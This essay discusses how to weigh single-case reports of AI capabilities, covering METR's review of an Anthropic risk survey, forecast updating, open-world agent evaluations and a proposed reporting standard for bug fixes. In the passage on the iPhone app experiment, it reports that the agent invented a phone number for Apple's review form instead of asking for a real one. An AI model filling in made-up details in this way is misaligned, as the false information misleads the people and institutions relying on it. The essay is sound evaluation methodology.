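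The follow-ups may well have cleared up real misunderstandings. METR saw only summaries of them and had no reason to think that Anthropic had applied strong pressure. But Anthropic questioned only the people whose answers implied more risk. If some of the other eleven had also misread the question, nobody found out, so the corrections could move the result only toward lower risk.

METR also criticised the survey's wording, in which staff were told that the survey would help decide whether a stricter safety level applied and were asked about abilities "we don't expect to see". An engineer who praises a model at a product launch helps to sell it, but one who rated the model highly in this survey could have brought new restrictions on it. Insiders may therefore exaggerate or understate a model's abilities, depending on what the company will do with their answers.

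METR agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of evidence from outside the report. METR's own tests showed the model's limits, and months of public use had produced no credible account of it automating a field of research. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and Anthropic could have blocked publication of the review, though it removed nothing.

By August, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

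### What a changed timeline adds

When engineers shorten their timelines, the change is evidence for other people only because of what the engineers saw that those people haven't seen.

Suppose an engineer thought there was a 10% chance that AI would take over most programming by 2027, and after watching a model work for a month thinks the chance is 20%. The engineer's odds have gone from 1:9 to 1:4, so the engineer judged the month's evidence strong enough to multiply the odds by 2.25. A stranger who trusts that judgement, and who started at 5%, can multiply odds of 1:19 by 2.25 to get about 11%. The stranger doesn't have to adopt the engineer's 20%, which also reflects the engineer's earlier beliefs.

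An engineer's changed timeline should change other people's minds only if the engineer gives both the old and new dates. Albert gave neither, so a reader can't tell whether his colleagues moved from 2060 to 2055 or from 2040 to 2027.

A reader who has already raised their estimate because of the bug fix shouldn't raise it again because the same fix impressed an engineer, since that would count one fact twice. Similarly, five engineers who watched the same fix would still give the stranger a single factor of 2.25, or somewhat more if they had checked each other's reasoning. If two engineers had raised their estimates equally because of two unrelated experiences, the stranger could multiply the odds by 2.25 twice and would reach 21%.

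Readers don't know how hard the bug in Albert's case was. The engineer's surprise suggests that it wasn't trivial, which adds something to the statement that the model fixed a bug. If Albert published the patch, readers could judge the difficulty for themselves, and the engineer's surprise would add little further evidence.

Repeated updates in the same direction should also make a reader suspicious. A forecaster who expects to be impressed by the next model should shorten their timeline now. An engineer who shortens theirs at every release has either had a run of bad luck or expected too little all along. If they expected too little, the latest change mostly corrects that old mistake, and a reader who never made it needn't copy the change.

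AI Productivity's *AI Forecaster Ajeya Cotra Says Agent Capabilities Are Doubling Every 3.5 Months* describes a better-documented change from early 2026. Cotra, a researcher at METR, revised predictions she had made a month before and said she had underestimated how fast software agents would improve. Readers could compare the two sets of predictions and look at her reasons, which included agents going from five-hour to twelve-hour tasks in ten weeks. But the data were public, so someone who already knew them should have changed their mind very little on hearing that Cotra had changed hers.

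The same applies to METR's assessment of Anthropic, which led many people to expect faster progress, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement). Someone who follows twenty of these people might see twenty shortened timelines in a week, all because of that assessment.

### Whether Albert's forecast came true

Albert predicted in June 2024 that language models would write "a large percentage of code" within a year. The evidence from 2025 doesn't show whether they did. AI World's count of 2% of pull requests in October 2025, four months after the deadline, makes the forecast look badly wrong for open-source software. But that count misses AI help that leaves no visible trace, which may have produced most of the AI-written code at the time.

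Companies varied a good deal in how much of their code AI wrote. Honeycomb, a software company, says it experimented slowly with AI in 2025 until use rose in October. By June 2026, AI accounted for at least 82.6% of its new lines of code. The AI companies were probably well ahead. Redwood doubted that the share at Anthropic was as high as 90%, but it could still have been large. In May 2026, Anthropic put Claude's share of its new code at over 80%.

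Albert's forecast probably came true on time or soon after if he meant leading AI companies, but it was probably too early if he meant all code everywhere. He was right about the direction, and by 2026 his forecast looked much better than a prediction that models would remain a minor aid.

Even if AI writes 80% of a company's code, that doesn't show that its engineers get several times as much done. Redwood Research guessed that a share of 90% would less than double engineers' productivity, since AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code of little value. A reader replied that good organisations hold developers responsible for what they submit, so Redwood's explanation would mean that the quality of Anthropic's code had fallen a long way. Both could be partly right, because a well-written tool that saves someone two minutes a month is good code with little value.

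### What a correct forecast does for a witness

Goldman thinks a record of past success may be the best evidence a novice can get about an expert. People who can't calculate when the next solar eclipse will happen can still see whether an astronomer predicted it correctly. An astronomer who keeps getting the date right must know something that other people don't.

Eclipse predictions are persuasive because they are precise, astronomers make many of them, and a guesser would almost always be wrong. Albert made only one forecast, and it was vague. Suppose someone with real insight into the models would have been right with a forecast this vague 90% of the time, and someone who was merely optimistic about AI would have been right 75% of the time. A reader who thought Albert equally likely to be either should raise the probability that he had real insight from 50% to about 55%.

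His own company also had some control over whether the forecast came true, since Anthropic's managers can encourage staff to use Claude. Being right about how much code AI would write is also weak evidence about whether an unnamed bug was hard. Amodei's claim of 90% was more useful to outsiders, even though it counted against him, because it was specific enough for Redwood to test.

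## How to make a single case count as evidence

Most of what Albert left out of his story is easy to record, and recording it makes a case far more useful to outside readers. Since early 2025, researchers and companies have published several tests in which an agent works on one long task and people then study what it did. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) calls these open-world evaluations, and much of its advice on running them also applies to a report about one bug.

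### What open-world evaluations can show

Kapoor and colleagues look for five features in an evaluation. The agent works in a real setting, with live websites, platforms or customers. The task would take a person days or weeks. There is only one task, or a handful. People can step in to help the agent past obstacles unrelated to the ability under test, such as a CAPTCHA (a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots). The evaluators judge the agent mainly by reading its logs, the record of everything it did, rather than by an average score. An evaluation doesn't need all five, and some of their examples ran in closed test environments.

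They argue that the number of cases a researcher needs depends on the question. Estimating an average success rate takes many attempts, but a few may be enough to find out what an agent can do at its best, if it has a large budget and help with incidental obstacles. They also want early warning, because something an agent can do today only at great expense may soon be cheap and common, and a documented success gives companies and governments time to prepare.

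A single success is better evidence of what an agent can do than a single failure is of what it can't. A success shows that the agent can do at least that much, whereas an agent that failed might have succeeded with a better scaffold or more money.

Kapoor and colleagues admit that such tests lack standardisation and are hard to reproduce. With so few runs, luck can affect the result more than the choice of agent does, so the tests can't be used to rank models. A success under favourable conditions is also weak evidence of how a typical attempt would go. Judging the work takes experts, and even they may miss things in logs that run to hundreds of millions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). When people help, it can be hard to tell how much the agent did. And if the agent can use the internet, it may look up an answer.

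### The iPhone app

Kapoor and his colleagues run a project called CRUX (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations). In its first experiment, an agent had to build an iPhone app and get it into the App Store. The team kept the programming easy because they wanted to know whether the agent could handle security certificates, a privacy policy, compliance forms and Apple's reviewers.

The agent was Claude Opus 4.6 in a general-purpose scaffold called OpenClaw. The team spent about eight hours on the setup and did two practice runs without submitting anything to Apple. In the real run, the agent took about 45 minutes to write a breathing-exercise app, publish a privacy policy, fill in the forms and submit the app. Apple approved it ten days later.

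The run cost about $1,000, of which only $25 went on development and submission. Almost all the rest went on checking every five minutes whether Apple had replied. Partway through, the agent switched unprompted to a cheaper way of checking, which cut the cost from $35 an hour to $3.

The agent made two errors. It couldn't find login details that the team had given it earlier, so a person had to step in. It also invented a phone number for Apple's review form instead of asking for a real one, and nobody noticed until the team studied the logs. People stepped in four other times because of Apple's rules or a crash in the scaffold. Kapoor and colleagues don't count these against the agent, but they note that blaming the crash on the infrastructure was a judgment call.

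The experiment shows that agents could get an app through Apple's approval process in early 2026 with little help. It doesn't show how often they would succeed or, because Apple raised no objections, how they would respond to a rejection. The approval is also weak evidence of the app's quality, since the app has a sound switch that does nothing and its listing had a badly formatted screenshot.

### The C compiler

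A compiler translates code into instructions a processor can run. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes having 16 agents write one from scratch for the programming language C. The agents ran Claude Opus 4.6 for two weeks, over nearly 2,000 sessions, and cost just under $20,000.

They produced about 100,000 lines of code. The compiler can build a working Linux kernel for three families of processors. It can also build several well-known databases and the game Doom, and it passes 99% of most standard compiler test suites.

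Carlini, who works at Anthropic, also lists what went wrong. The agents couldn't write one component that Linux needs to start on ordinary PCs, so for that step their compiler calls GCC, the established open-source compiler. Their own tools for the last stages of compilation were still buggy. The programs their compiler produces run less efficiently than those GCC produces with all its optimisations off. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these problems, but new features and repairs kept breaking things that had worked.

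The agents wrote the code without supervision, but they relied heavily on Carlini's preparation. He put most of his effort into tests and other feedback that showed them whether they were making progress. When they reached the Linux kernel, all 16 got stuck on the same bug and overwrote one another's fixes. Carlini then wrote a test that compiled most of the kernel with GCC and only some files with the new compiler. If the resulting kernel failed, the new compiler had probably miscompiled some of those files, so each agent could work on a different bug. Engineers fixing an ordinary bug rarely have a finished, correct program like GCC to compare against.

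The agents had no internet access, so they couldn't look up another compiler's code, but the model could still have recalled some, since it had presumably seen open-source compilers in its training data. Carlini had given earlier models the same task. Opus 4.5 was the first to produce a compiler that passed large test suites, but it couldn't compile any large real project. Those failures make the later success more informative, because they show that the task was hard enough to distinguish between models.

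Programmers disagreed sharply about the result. Willison (2026) reports that Chris Lattner, who has worked on several widely used compilers, was generally impressed. But the first issue on the project's public page was titled "Hello world does not compile", referring to the short program beginners write first. Kapoor and colleagues think much of the disagreement arose because Carlini hadn't said precisely what he was measuring. The compiler is strong evidence that agents can work productively for two weeks on a well-specified task, but much weaker evidence that they can write software other people could depend on.

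### Two research papers

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a later CRUX experiment. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to a leading conference but not yet published. The agents had six days and $3,000 of model use for each question, plus access to specialised chips for experiments. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the agents' versions.

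The human experts rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents handled all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, but they gave up their best ideas after small, unconvincing tests. AI reviewers criticised many of the weaknesses that the human experts later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats, and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

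The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and two papers are a small sample. But a different model in a different scaffold, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra in Codex, failed in much the same way on one of the questions, so OpenClaw is less likely to have caused the failure. Stronger models have come out since, so the result may already be out of date.

Before the experiment, Kirgis and colleagues asked twelve collaborators what they expected. The median respondent gave the agents a 30% chance of at least a weak acceptance. Nine of the eleven who answered a question about engineering wrongly expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. Unlike Albert's remark about timelines, written predictions like these let readers see which results should have surprised people.

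The experiment also shows why published logs matter. *Transect* (2026) re-examines one of the runs with a new log-reading tool, including how the agent used its allotted compute and coordinated the agents it delegated work to. Nobody can re-examine Albert's case this way.

Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) predicts much more testing of open-ended work, perhaps "in the form of repeated case studies". Repetition would help with the greatest weakness of these experiments if researchers also publish the cases that fail.

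### A reporting standard for bug fixes

Kapoor and colleagues recommend that evaluators say what they are measuring, document every intervention, publish logs, monitor the agent as it works, do practice runs and report costs. A bug fix is a smaller task than a compiler, but it raises extra questions, such as whether the maintainers accepted the patch. The table lists nine things a good report of a fix would include and scores the two cases on each.

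| What to report | Rival explanation it helps rule out | June 2024 report | Matplotlib issue #209 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug named before the attempt | Someone picked the best result from many bugs | No | Partly: the issue was famous, but nobody announced the attempt |
| Model version and scaffold | Another version, or better tools, made the difference | Partly: the date identifies the model, but not the scaffold | Yes: Opus 4.5 in Claude Code |
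| Number of attempts | The model got lucky | No | Partly: four or five rounds in one session, with no repeat |
| Every human intervention | A person did the hard part | No | Partly: a summary and a short quotation |
| Full logs | The agent cheated, or the reporter forgot or left out something important | No | No |
| The patch | The bug was trivial, or the patch only hid the symptom | No | Yes, in its final form |
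| The maintainers' decision | The fix worked for one user but was unfit for the library | No | Yes: merged and released, though the contributor is a maintainer |
| Cost in money and working time | Fixing the bug by hand would have been cheaper | No | Partly: time, but not money |
| Search for an earlier public fix | The model recalled or looked up the answer | No | Partly: the issue was still open, but the account mentions no search |

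The answers for Albert's report are one "partly" and eight "no". For issue #209, they are three "yes", five "partly" and one "no", although Shambaugh was writing a blog post, not running an experiment.

The items aren't equally important, so readers shouldn't simply add up the scores. The patch and a list of interventions matter most for judging whether the model was capable of the fix. The number of attempts and the way the bug was chosen matter more for estimating how often it would succeed. Full logs are the most useful item, since they can confirm which model was used, the interventions and much of the cost. But they can't show that there were no other attempts, because someone can publish the log of a success and delete the rest.

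The matplotlib case also has this weakness. *Fifteen Years in Fifty Minutes* mentions an open call for anyone on the internet to solve issue #209, so other people may have tried agents on it and failed. Shambaugh writes that he tried Claude Code on it "on a whim", and he might never have written about it if the agent had failed.

The search for an earlier fix should cover forks of the library as well as the project's own page. It should also record when any fix was published, because one published after the attempt can't have helped the model. If the agent had internet access, the logs should include the pages it opened.

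### A study that could replace the anecdote

To measure a success rate, a study could sample bugs at random and record every attempt.

The researchers would recruit 40 open-source projects and draw five open bug reports at random from each, 200 in all. Before any agent saw a report, a programmer would check that the bug was real and could still be reproduced. The researchers would replace unsuitable reports with others drawn at random, and publish how many they replaced and why.

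The testers would then commit to one model, scaffold and budget, and publish the list of bugs. They would record each attempt in a public log before it started, so that they could not leave out failures. Only the first attempt at each bug would count towards the main result, but they would repeat the test on 50 of the bugs to measure how much the result depended on luck.

Maintainers would review the patches without knowing who wrote them. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) shows that such a review is practical but needs a human comparison, since maintainers turn down many human fixes too. Open bugs have no merged fix to compare with, so the researchers would have to pay programmers to fix 100 of the same bugs, chosen at random, and mix their patches in with the agent's. Two of METR's practices are also worth copying. It never gave reviewers two patches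 for the same issue in one batch, and it paid a bonus to maintainers whose peers rated their reviews highly.

Agents and programmers should each get one chance to revise their work after seeing the reviewer's comments. The study would report the decisions before and after revision. The maintainers would learn who wrote each patch only after those decisions were made, and would then decide whether to actually merge it under their project's rules on AI.

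For a success rate p measured on n independent bugs, the usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), which is widest when p is 50%. But bugs from the same project tend to be alike, so five of them provide less information than five unrelated bugs. With five bugs per project and a correlation of 0.1 between results within a project, the variance is multiplied by 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.4, and the margin of error by √1.4, or about 1.18.

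| Bugs in the sample | Margin if all bugs are independent | Margin with five bugs per project |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | ±22 points | ±26 points |
| 50 | ±14 points | ±16 points |
| 200 | ±7 points | ±8 points |
| 400 | ±5 points | ±6 points |

With 200 bugs, a measured fix rate of 50% would mean a true rate of roughly 42% to 58%. This would have been precise enough to test Anthropic's June 2024 claim. If Claude 3 Opus had fixed 38% of the 200 bugs and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had fixed 64% of the same set, the margin of error on the 26-point difference would have been about 11 points.

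After six months, the researchers would check how many merged fixes had been reversed or repaired. This could reveal a serious problem but not a small one. If four of the agent's 100 merged fixes later needed repair, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 10%, which is too wide a range to show whether the agent's fixes lasted better or worse than human ones.

A company or research group could afford the study. If maintainers and programmers earn $150 an hour, as in METR's first productivity trial, reviewing the 300 patches would cost $45,000, allowing an hour for both reviews of each patch. The 100 human fixes would cost another $30,000 at two hours each, and the agent's 200 main attempts would cost at most $5,000, at up to $25 each. The total comes to about $80,000, four times the cost of Carlini's compiler, before counting the repeat runs and the researchers' own time.

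The results would still need careful interpretation, because projects that agreed to take part might be friendlier to AI than most. A backlog of open bugs also contains many that people found too hard or too dull to fix, so a model might do better on the kind of bug that Albert's colleague ran into at work. The tested model might be out of date by the time of the follow-up, so the study would be worth repeating on new bugs for each major model release.

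### Whether such demands would silence useful reports

One objection is that engineers who notice something new are busy, and many would say nothing if they had to meet nine requirements before posting. Other people would then learn about new abilities later, which would defeat the purpose of early warning.

The objection is a good reason not to require people to meet the standard before posting. Researchers can use an informal report to decide what to test, even when the report is weak evidence by itself. Readers can still use the standard to decide how much to believe. Someone who doesn't know how many attempts there were can write "I didn't count", and readers can allow for that.

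Most of the items also take little time to report. In one more message, Albert could have named the library and scaffold, linked to the patch and said what the engineer did. Full logs are harder to share because they may contain a company's private code. A report about a security flaw may have to wait until the maintainers have fixed it. Kapoor and colleagues told Apple about their experiment four weeks before they published it, because spammers could use the same method to flood the App Store.

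Naming the bug in advance is the only requirement that an engineer surprised by a fix can't meet, because the surprise comes after the attempt. But they can post the story straight away, announce that they will give the model the next ten bugs they encounter, and report all ten results. Ten bugs would leave a margin of error of about 30 percentage points, which is far too wide to compare two good models but usually narrow enough to distinguish a model that fixes half of an engineer's bugs from one that got lucky once.
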